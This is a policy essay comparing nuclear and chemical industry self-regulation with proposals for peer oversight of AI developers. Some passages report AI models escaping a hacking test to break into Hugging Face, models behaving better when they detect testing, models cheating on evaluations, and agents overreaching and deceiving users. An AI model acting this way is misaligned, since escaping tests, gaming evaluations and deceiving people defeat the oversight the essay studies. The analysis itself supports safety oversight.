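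INPO's secrecy prevents outsiders from checking its work. Someone who lives near a nuclear plant can't look up its grade. If INPO grades a plant too generously, no newspaper or academic can compare the grade with the plant's later record and point out the mistake. INPO raised Peach Bottom's grade before the shutdown, and the public knows this only because the file on that plant came out. Nobody outside the industry knows how often the same thing has happened at other plants.

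The corrosion that workers found at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in March 2002 showed how much an evaluation can miss. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel and eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The corrosion had gone on for years, and staff had got used to its many signs, including boric acid deposits on the lid and air filters that clogged with rust and acid and had to be replaced repeatedly.

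Neither INPO's visiting teams nor the NRC's inspectors, some of whom worked at the plant full time, stopped the corrosion during those years. The NRC had also let the company postpone a safety inspection of the lid for several weeks. Both kinds of inspector can be too ready to accept a plant's own explanation for an odd symptom, so Davis-Besse is a poor argument for replacing peer evaluation with government inspection. In 2004 INPO responded with a set of safety culture principles, one of which was that staff should keep a questioning attitude. The corrosion was the second case of an unused warning at Davis-Besse, after the 1977 valve failure that should have been a warning to Three Mile Island.

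### Who could inspect an AI developer

The peers who visited Peach Bottom came from utilities that mostly sold power in other territories, so they had little to gain commercially from what they learned. An AI developer's peers, by contrast, are its competitors. An engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would see training methods valuable to Google and couldn't forget them afterward.

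OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited version of peer evaluation in the summer of 2025. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, the connection outside programmers use to reach a model. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The Claude models were good at sticking to their original instructions when a user tried to talk them into abandoning them. They were generally worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70 percent of the time.

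Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models also found problems. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, and o3 did best. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, and gave detailed help with making drugs.

The exercise showed that rivals can find and publish faults in one another's models, but it didn't produce anything like an INPO grade. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because each company knew its own models better and had better access to them. One of its tests replayed conversations in which people had tricked OpenAI's models into breaking their instructions. The Claude models did well, as OpenAI had expected, because nobody had designed those tricks with Claude in mind. INPO avoids this bias by judging every plant against the same written objectives.

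Access was a bigger limitation. Each company saw only the other's publicly released models, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out. Neither company could watch a model in training, interview the people responsible for it or read records of past incidents.

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies discussed a more formal arrangement in 2026. According to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, the agreement would have been legally binding, but it again covered only API access to models already on sale, and each company promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that they got as far as drawing up contracts, then dropped the plan for reasons that nobody has made public.

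Ehsan suggests two reasons why a company might back out of such a deal. A tester can use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. A written warning also creates legal risk. Elon Musk has pointed out that if a developer releases a model after a rival has warned about it, and the model then causes harm, the developer's liability "would be enormous". A company's lawyers would hate that risk, but it is an advantage for safety. Pate's letter worked similarly, because after January 1988 no director of Philadelphia Electric could claim not to have known.

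One possible solution is to let rivals contribute their expertise by writing tests, but not let them run the tests. OpenAI found it useful that some of Anthropic's scenarios covered subjects outside its usual focus, such as whistleblowing. Developers could contribute tests like these to SAFA, and SAFA's staff or an independent evaluator could run them on unreleased models. SAFA would still need people who could interpret the results, and most of them work for a developer or used to.

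### Evaluators inside the company

Testing a finished model would miss much of what INPO looks for at a plant. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for a long time before releasing it. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a worrying result. Some models can detect when they are being tested and, like operators with an evaluator in the control room, may behave better than usual. Apollo hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but Peach Bottom supports its argument, since the engineers who were there on every shift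 found out more than the teams that visited once a year.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), they would get desks, access badges and a view of the company's training and safety procedures. They could publish key findings without editorial control and report what access Anthropic had refused them. Musk and Altman expressed support within hours. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

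The team has six people, with company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings before publication. Some power of this kind is hard to avoid, because a report on a model's knowledge of biological weapons could itself be dangerous. But it is in tension with the promise of no editorial control, and readers can't tell from a redacted report whether the missing part was dangerous or only embarrassing. A neutral person could review disputed redactions, or METR could at least publish the number of redactions and the reason for each.

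METR's publications would still tell the public more than INPO's do. But employees may be more guarded with evaluators who publish than with INPO. INPO's practice suggests a compromise in which evaluators publish their conclusions and privately tell the chief executive who said what.

Independence is harder to arrange. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The objection to social ties would apply to almost anyone qualified. People in nuclear power also have close ties. In 1988 a Pennsylvania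 utility commissioner complained that the NRC's chairman, two of Philadelphia Electric's new executives and one of its directors were all former admirals from the nuclear navy. The objection to revocable access is more serious, because an evaluator who can lose access at any time has a reason to soften its criticism.

Funding creates a similar problem. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator. INPO's members pool their dues, so no single utility pays for its own inspection, and SAFA could fund AI evaluators the same way. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)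 acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. SAFA could also write the missing access rules. They should cover a company's internal investigations, since Philadelphia Electric tried to keep those files from INPO.

More oversight can do harm. Pate criticized Philadelphia Electric's recovery plans for adding so many independent reviewers and committees that they would weaken the managers in charge of the plant. Anthropic says embedded evaluators don't reduce its responsibility for safety, but a busy manager could still treat a problem as the evaluators' job. The White House Accord's layers of control carry the same risk.

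Evaluators also need someone to act on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a developer's decisions. The General Electric engineers at Peach Bottom were in effect embedded evaluators. Philadelphia Electric paid them and put them on every shift but ignored their reports. They made a difference because they could call the NRC. METR can publish a warning about Anthropic, but no US agency has standing authority to shut down a model comparable to the authority the NRC used to shut down Peach Bottom. The closest substitute SAFA could offer is INPO's last step. SAFA's members could agree in advance that an evaluator whose warning goes unanswered may take it directly to the company's board, with copies to CAISI and the other members.

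## When rivals share one reputation

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, utilities accepted INPO's inspections and embarrassing grades partly because a second accident at any company's plant might have closed the whole industry. Rees quotes INPO's founding chairman, who concluded that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Investors saw it the same way, and electric utility shares as a group lost value after the accident. Barnett and King noted in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that regulators had not approved a new US nuclear plant since the accident.

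Companies that share a common fate have a reason to care about one another's safety, but helping a rival can still hurt a company's own business. Utilities had little to lose by helping one another because they hardly competed. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), count this lack of competition among INPO's advantages, along with the small number of companies and the NRC's power to punish them.

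Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but they competed with one another, which makes them a closer match for AI developers. There is also much better public data on what their self-regulation achieved.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

On December 3, 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Union Carbide's chairman called it "an industry issue". That was self-serving, but it turned out to be right. Insurers grew wary of anything involving chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public. A vice president at Dow Chemical later said that a company could have the best record in the world and still suffer if another company had an accident.

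The share of Americans with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, according to King and Lenox. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in October 1989 with a program called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The codes prescribed procedures but did not require specific results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

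One of the association's board members described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and no one was required to verify their assessments. The association could revoke a company's membership but had never done so for breaking the codes.

### Did members become cleaner or safer?

King and Lenox tested the program with the emissions reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of product. A facility that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty for its kind, so the method didn't penalize a company just for being large or for working in a dirty part of the industry.

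The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. They then improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The safest conclusion is that joining did not speed up a company's progress.

Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members' improvement sped up. Without that comparison, the industry's record would have looked like a success, because its total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's long-term improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

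A dirty company has a good reason to join a program like this, because if it is sued over a spill, it can show that it followed the industry's accepted practices. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, compares this protection to insurance, which attracts the people most likely to claim. With Jennifer Nash, Lenox looked for the same pattern in four trade association programs, using a sample of more than 4,000 companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier companies tended to join at least one program, and cleaner companies tended to join another. The programs that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members who broke the rules, and the less successful ones did not. Lenox presents expulsion as a likely explanation for the difference, though four programs are too few to prove it.

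Barnett and King studied 735 companies to test whether Responsible Care protected companies' share prices from one another's accidents. They took 92 accidents from 1980 to 2000 that hurt or killed someone, and compared how other chemical companies' shares moved over the next five days with what the market would have predicted. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share price. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1 percent, roughly what the companies responsible for the accidents lost on average over the whole study. After the program began, the loss was negligible.

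The 0.3 percent figure is rough, because only about 4 percent of the observations come from before Bhopal. The later fall is better supported. Barnett and King checked whether investors had simply forgotten Bhopal and found no sign that they had.

The benefit appeared when the accident happened at a member company, and non-members gained as much as members did. Barnett and King think openness explains the effect. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association helped them respond quickly after accidents. It also spent millions on advertising. So Responsible Care seems to have calmed investors in the same years that it failed to make its members cut pollution faster. A trade association can protect its members by changing how people see them, which is often easier than changing what they do. SAFA could also come to rely on image if it spent its first year publishing reassuring statements.

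The program did better on accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in the hospital. Member plants had more of these accidents, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 at other plants. But companies with dangerous plants may be keener to join, so the raw comparison could be misleading.

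To get around this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran looked for a factor that made companies more likely to join but had no direct effect on accidents. They used the share of a company's toxic emissions that fell under strict federal air pollution rules. A company with a large share had to clean up anyway, so the program's pollution code cost it little extra. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent. The result is significant only at the 10 percent level, and they found no clear effect on fatal accidents. It also depends heavily on the adjustment, since membership is associated with more accidents in the raw figures.

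If the estimate is right, members improved on accidents but not on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation is that accidents were already costing companies money through lawsuits and insurance, and managers could prevent some of them fairly cheaply by giving safety more attention. Responsible Care pushed them to do so by requiring chief executives to sign annual safety reports and exposing them to peer pressure at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually required new equipment and often saved the company nothing.

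A voluntary AI body would probably have the same strengths and weaknesses. It could help developers stop agents from escaping a test, because an escape is expensive and humiliating for the company responsible. It would have much less effect where safety meant holding back a profitable model.

### The audits that came later

The chemical association tightened its program slowly. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* dates the first outside checks to 1994, when members could choose to have a team of industry managers and outsiders verify their systems. The team checked, for example, that a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. In 1996 the association's board began giving the names of lagging companies to a committee, which urged them to do more. Some companies reportedly left the association instead. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members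 on some aspects of their performance and send everyone the list, a milder version of the meeting at which INPO showed chief executives one another's grades.

King and Lenox's study added to the pressure. King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that, after some resistance, the industry changed the program's leadership, added third-party verification and designed a system for disciplining members. King and two colleagues later found that participants were more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. The finding is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the audits, and King was cautious about it.

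The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo third-party audits and that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6 percent since 2017. A year earlier, the council reported a 2 percent increase since 2017, which it attributed to many more facilities reporting. These figures cover only members, so they can't show whether the audits helped. King and Lenox found the original program's weakness by comparing members with nonmembers.

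### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. The models escaped the test environment, compromised OpenAI's own research systems and broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited weaknesses in the software Hugging Face uses to process data, and the models then gained wider access rights and moved through the company's internal network.

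*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. The agents reached internal credentials and five customer datasets, which seemed to contain material related to the tests. Hugging Face found no tampered software distributed to users, though this doesn't rule out other access.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose model was behind it. On July 21 OpenAI said its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were responsible. OpenAI's technical report in August attributed most of the activity to an internal research model (Underhill, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*).

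An incident like this could hurt every developer if people blame AI in general, but if they blame OpenAI, its customers may move to Anthropic or Google. Experience in other industries suggests that rivals gain less than one might expect. Barnett and King cite research on car recalls in which General Motors' shares fell further than those of Ford or Chrysler when one of the other two recalled its cars.

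Much of the reaction to the break-in was about AI in general. The break-in started a debate over whether AI needed stronger guardrails and how far agents could act on their own, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). In ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*, one commentator raised concerns about the safeguards on Western AI models as a group. The government's response also covered the whole industry, since the White House Accord's request about hacking applied to all six signatories. By then Anthropic and Meta had their own incidents to explain, so neither could easily advertise itself as the safe alternative.

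It is unclear whether OpenAI lost customers to its rivals. There is reason to think that AI developers share a reputation less completely than chemical companies did. Nash observes that shared reputations are strongest among companies that sell to other manufacturers, because the public hears about the dangers of their products and rarely notices the benefits. Drug companies also sell chemicals, and a 1998 study attributed more than 100,000 American deaths a year to drug side effects. But patients feel the benefits directly, and the drug industry saw no need for a code like Responsible Care. People also use chatbots directly, and they know ChatGPT and Claude by name, while few know who makes industrial solvents.

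The break-in was also small compared with Three Mile Island or Bhopal. In Barnett and King's data, chemical companies suffered much more from one another's ordinary accidents after a catastrophe changed how people saw the industry. AI may not have reached that point. Developers could compete over small incidents for years and learn only after a disaster that they had always been vulnerable to one another's failures.

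### Fear of rivals and fear of the technology

The clearest evidence of rivalry came in 2026, when Anthropic dropped its safety guarantee for new model releases. The company said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mark Thomas, who quotes the statement in his case for an AI self-regulatory organization, adds that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less time testing models before release.

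In September several of the same companies' leaders seemed more worried about the technology than about one another. The Straits Times reported that Dario Amodei called for slower AI development on September 12 and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the idea. Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Two days after Amodei's call, Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wrote that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent it might be running out.

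Others in the industry rejected the alarm. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called such predictions irresponsible and said they had no basis in science. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accepted that AI needed guardrails but accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" and objected to their deciding whose interests the rules would protect. Chatbot subscribers soon sued over the calls, according to the Associated Press. Huang and Gomez both had commercial reasons to object, since a slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales and Cohere competes with the companies that would write the rules. But a slowdown could also benefit the leading developers if it made catching up harder for smaller companies.

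Anthropic's changed commitment is stronger evidence than the September calls, because a speech carries little risk for a chief executive, while delaying a release can lose a company customers. The two can be reconciled, since a company that fears both the technology and its competitors will refuse to slow down alone but ask for everyone to slow down together. If that describes Anthropic, it should prefer a binding rule to a voluntary one, because a voluntary rule would leave it at risk of slowing down alone, the problem it complained about.

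INPO is a misleading model for AI in this respect, because its members could act on their common fear without first solving the problem of competition. AI developers would have to solve it first. Responsible Care shows what tends to happen when competitors share a fear and promise to behave better, but nobody checks or punishes them. SAFA would need outside audits and a credible penalty from the start, which the chemical industry took more than a decade to introduce.

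### What rivals can afford to share

Because AI developers compete, sharing some kinds of information hurts them much more than sharing others. A report on how an agent escaped from a test shows other developers where their own defenses may be weak, and it needn't reveal how to train a better model. OpenAI published this kind of lesson in its August report on the Hugging Face break-in. Sharing training methods would hurt a developer most, because a rival could use them to win customers within months.

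Safety techniques are harder to classify. A method that stops a model from making things up improves safety, but it also makes the model easier to sell, so the company that invents it has a reason to keep it secret. King and Lenox suggest that a leading company will share valuable know-how with weaker rivals when it gains more from the industry's better reputation than from secrecy. This is most likely for a large company that depends heavily on one industry. OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike Google, depend on AI for nearly all their business, but they also have the most to lose if a rival overtakes them.

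SAFA could therefore begin with incidents and near misses. Fear of embarrassment would still discourage reporting, because competitors' salespeople could quote a frank account of a failure. SAFA's staff could remove the company's name before circulating a report, though with so few frontier developers, the others would often guess which one it was. A rule that every member must report would help more, because no company would stand out for reporting its failures.

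Lenox also suggests that governments reduce the problem of shared reputations by publishing reliable data on individual companies, as the US does for toxic emissions. If customers and regulators could compare developers' safety records, a careless developer would bear more of the blame for its own mistakes and a careful one could win business. Developers would then have somewhat less reason to help one another. The data would still be worth publishing, because the chemical industry's shared reputation led companies to do a lot of public relations and very little extra to reduce pollution.

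## Agreeing on what to measure

Publishing safety data on individual companies helps only if the companies can't dismiss the figures. Peach Bottom's managers could be defensive about INPO's grade because a grade is a judgment, and executives can always believe the inspectors misjudged the plant. Executives have a harder time disputing a count of breakdowns that their own staff reported under a definition their company helped write.

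Pat Haggerty, who had served on the Kemeny Commission, called for "an adequate, quantitative measure" of how the whole industry and each utility were doing at INPO's first workshop for chief executives in May 1980. INPO's account of the years that followed appears in an NRC file, *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators* (Taylor, 1989). Utilities started with indicators of their own choosing. By late 1984 INPO was circulating a report with 45 different figures, and the next year it worked with utilities, reactor manufacturers and independent experts to cut the list to ten performance indicators, which every member calculates in the same way. Each utility then set its own targets for 1990, which were on average tougher than the baseline INPO had recommended.

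INPO also tried to measure maintenance, using figures such as overdue jobs and overtime hours. It gave up on comparing plants this way because the figures didn't match what evaluators found on site, and most were easy to manipulate.

### What nuclear plants count

Capacity factor is the electricity a plant produces as a percentage of the most it could produce. INPO uses a similar measure, capability factor, which excludes losses outside the managers' control, such as those caused by a grid fault. Both are partly business measures. A plant can score well because it rarely breaks down or because it keeps running when it should stop for repairs. INPO's first president, Dennis Wilkinson, warned that emphasizing capacity factor doesn't lead to safety, though he said a good capacity factor follows naturally from an emphasis on safety.

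Unplanned shutdowns are closer to safety. A "scram" is a rapid shutdown of the chain reaction, usually because equipment failed or somebody made a mistake. The plant then depends on its cooling systems to remove the remaining heat. Since a reactor that sits idle can't scram, the indicator adjusts for running time:

shutdowns per 7,000 hours = shutdowns × 7,000 ÷ hours the reactor was critical

A reactor is "critical" when it is sustaining a chain reaction. Two shutdowns in 8,000 critical hours give a rate of 2 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000 = 1.75, while the same number in 4,000 hours gives 3.5. The 7,000 hours represent a year of operation at about 80 percent availability, according to the NRC's *Changes to the Unplanned Scram and Unplanned Scram with Loss of Normal* (2000). The NRC doesn't calculate a rate for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours in a year, because a single shutdown could make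 the reactor look dangerous.

Safety system availability measures how much of the time backup equipment, such as emergency pumps and diesel generators, is ready to work. INPO did not settle on a definition until late 1987, after a pilot program, and revised it a year later. The indicator matters because a backup system can be broken for months without anyone noticing until the plant needs it.

The last main indicator is collective radiation exposure, the combined dose of everyone working at a plant. It tends to fall when equipment needs fewer repairs and managers plan work in radioactive areas well.

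### The trend since 1980

The table combines figures from *U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1998) and *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), both by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Boiling water and pressurized water reactors are the two types in commercial use in the US.

| | 1980 | 1997 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
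| **Capability factor** | 62.7% | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| **Unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours** | 7.3 | Almost 0 | 0 |
| **Radiation exposure per boiling water reactor (person-rem)** | 859 | 184 | |
| **Radiation exposure per pressurized water reactor (person-rem)** | 417 | 124 | |

The zero for 2000 is a median, so at least half of the reactors had no automatic shutdown that year, though some did. Turbomachinery International's *US nuclear plants exceptionally safe* reported that more than 90 percent of three important backup safety systems had met their availability goals for 12 years in a row.

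After 2000, reactors had little room left to improve. Their average capacity factor was 91 percent in 2025, according to the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of 95 reactors in the NRC's top performance category. That makes the category nearly useless for peer pressure, because a chief executive can't be embarrassed by a score that almost everyone shares.

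### Who deserves the credit

INPO, the NRC and electricity market reform could each have caused the improvement. The Nuclear Energy Institute credits INPO, the NRC, the utilities' safety culture and rules that focus on the biggest risks. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* lists mostly the NRC's own measures, such as posting at least two resident inspectors at every site. INPO said in 1989 that automatic shutdowns per reactor had fallen by a factor of 3.5 since 1980, and that the decline was clear before the NRC began tracking them. But the NRC had changed many other things after Three Mile Island, so the timing doesn't rule out the NRC as a cause.

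Market reform is easier to test. In the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to independent companies. A regulated utility could usually recover its costs from customers, but the new owners earned money only when their reactors ran. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram compared the reactors that were sold with those that regulated utilities kept. They found that deregulation and the accompanying mergers raised output by about 10 percent, mainly because the new owners kept outages short.

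An owner that loses money whenever a reactor stops might also be tempted to skip repairs. Catherine Hausman (2014) tested for this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, again comparing reactors before and after a sale with those that utilities kept. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and it improved on some measures.

Market reform can't explain most of the early progress, though. About two-thirds of the rise in capability factor between 1980 and 2000 had happened by 1997, before the sales, and automatic shutdowns had already fallen almost to zero. That leaves INPO and the NRC, and nobody can separate their effects cleanly, because every US nuclear utility belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, but INPO had no comparable group of non-members. The record fits the view that INPO helped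 a lot but doesn't prove it.

The utilities also had a financial reason to improve. In 1988 INPO told chief executives that progress on shutdowns, thermal efficiency and radioactive waste was saving the industry about $900 million a year. AI developers would probably make similar progress in reducing failures that annoy customers, such as agents deleting files, but it is less clear that they would reduce failures customers never see.

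### Managing the number

In September 1989 INPO's president, Zack Pate, complained to the NRC that its use of the indicators could cause an accident. Operators sometimes need to shut a reactor down by hand. If they know the NRC will count the shutdown against their plant, they may wait a little longer to see whether the problem goes away. Pate compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration pressing pilots to fly on schedule. INPO had reviewed 61 recent NRC assessments of plants, and 37 mentioned automatic shutdowns. INPO knew of several events since early 1988 in which operators had been slow to shut down, though it conceded that it couldn't blame these delays directly on the NRC.

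Pate's best evidence came from a plant that an NRC regional office had pressed to reduce its backlog of repair requests. The staff became reluctant to file new ones. INPO's evaluators then found that an exceptionally large share of the plant's defects were missing from the repair system, so the backlog could shrink without the plant becoming safer.

INPO had a stake in this, since it wanted the indicators to remain a tool for utility managers. The NRC's staff denied that misuse was widespread but agreed to issue clearer guidance. INPO's solution was to publish figures only for automatic shutdowns. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Reactor Trip Rate (RTR)* form also leaves out manual shutdowns, while the NRC still counts both.

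In 2000 the industry proposed a replacement that would count any unplanned shutdown completed within 15 minutes, whatever method the operators used. Thirteen plants tried it for six months and reported the same eight events under both definitions. But when NRC staff checked the records for 2000, they found that the new measure would probably have missed 13 of the year's 92 scrams. It also did nothing to reassure operators who were hesitant to shut down a reactor, so the NRC kept the existing measure, as it explained in *Results of the Pilot Test of the Proposed Changes to the Unplanned* (2002).

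Arguments like this have continued. The industry and NRC staff wrote the definitions together, and the Nuclear Energy Institute publishes them in a long manual, the *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013). Plants submit their figures every quarter, and NRC inspectors regularly check them. If a plant and the NRC disagree about whether an event counts, they can send the question to a joint working group, and the approved answer becomes part of the manual. In April 2026 the institute proposed dropping the indicator for scrams with complications, partly because it accounted for four of the eight questions submitted since 2022 (Riti, 2026, *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*). AI developers will probably need a similar way to settle disputes, because no definition will cover every case in advance.

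### What zero failures can prove

Nuclear operators count small failures because large ones are too rare to measure. Suppose that each trial of a system fails with probability p and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

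When p is small, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if an AI agent completes 300 test tasks without doing anything dangerous, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. A company that gave the agent 100,000 tasks a day could then see 1,000 dangerous actions a day. To show that the rate was below one in a million, the company would need about three million test tasks with no dangerous actions.

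The US has not had a reactor meltdown since 1979. If each of the 47 years since then counts as one trial, the record rules out only a rate higher than about one meltdown every 16 years. That rate would be too high, so the industry needs better evidence of safety than the absence of meltdowns.

Small failures help engineers judge the risk of large ones because engineers know how one can lead to the other. A shutdown is dangerous if the backup cooling fails, so engineers can learn something about the chance of a meltdown by tracking both shutdowns and the reliability of backup cooling. But these indicators can miss slow problems. Corrosion in a reactor's lid, like that at Davis-Besse, may not trigger a shutdown until the lid fails.

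The assumption of independence is a serious problem for AI. A model that passes one version of a test scenario will probably pass the others, so a thousand versions don't count as a thousand independent trials. Real users will also think of situations that the testers didn't. And if a model can detect that it is being tested, even three million trials without a failure may be weak evidence of how it will behave afterward.

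### Grades and policy checklists

The best-known comparison of AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, chose 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on those indicators. In the summer edition, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

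Five of the nine companies cooperated by answering the institute's survey, but the developers, unlike the utilities, didn't agree on the indicators. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could reasonably object that this measures its politics. The experts also choose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential, so a company can't work out exactly what would raise its grade from a C to a B.

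Most of the index is based on documents and company practices, which a model can't game by recognizing a test, although a few indicators use benchmarks that a model might recognize. No one knows whether the grades predict harm. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment, based on evidence collected up to June 3, and the following month its models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. This shows that a company can test more thoroughly than its rivals and still test unsafely, though one incident isn't enough to discredit the index.

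METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is narrower, recording which of nine elements appear in the safety policies of 12 companies. All 12 policies described safeguards for releasing models, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Although METR chose the categories, the companies have little reason to dispute the results because they wrote the policies. A model also can't affect the results by detecting that it is being tested, since METR reviewed only documents.

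However, the comparison covers promises, which companies can change. It used Anthropic's policy from before the company dropped its safety guarantee in 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. A checklist like METR's would work better as a condition of joining SAFA than as an indicator, because once every member had the required policy, the checklist couldn't show which members were following it.

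### Cheating rates

Grades and checklists mostly cover what companies do and promise. A cheating rate would instead measure how often a model completes a task by exploiting the test or its environment rather than solving the problem.

The rate at which models cheat on evaluations would be the closest thing AI has to a count of scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns). Cheating is frequent enough to measure. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute found it in all of its own capability evaluations. CyberScoop reported that the cheating included attacks on unrelated systems and that more capable models were no more likely to cheat. The researchers thought the cheating came from how developers train their models. If they are right, developers can lower the rate and can fairly be criticized when it is high.

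There are good reasons to think that cheating foreshadows worse behavior. The Hugging Face break-in may have been an attempt to cheat, since the agents reached what seemed to be test material. But nobody has shown that models that cheat less cause fewer incidents in ordinary use. AISI, a government body, also chose its own definition of cheating for its study. If developers adopted a cheating rate as a common indicator, they would have a reason to train their models on similar scenarios until the score improved. A model that recognized the scenarios could then behave well only in them, and its score would be misleading in the same way as the missing repair requests.

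### Counting incidents

Tracking incidents outside tests avoids some of these problems. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. METR decides what to include and scores each case, so developers have no formal say. Any harm has already happened by the time a case is listed.

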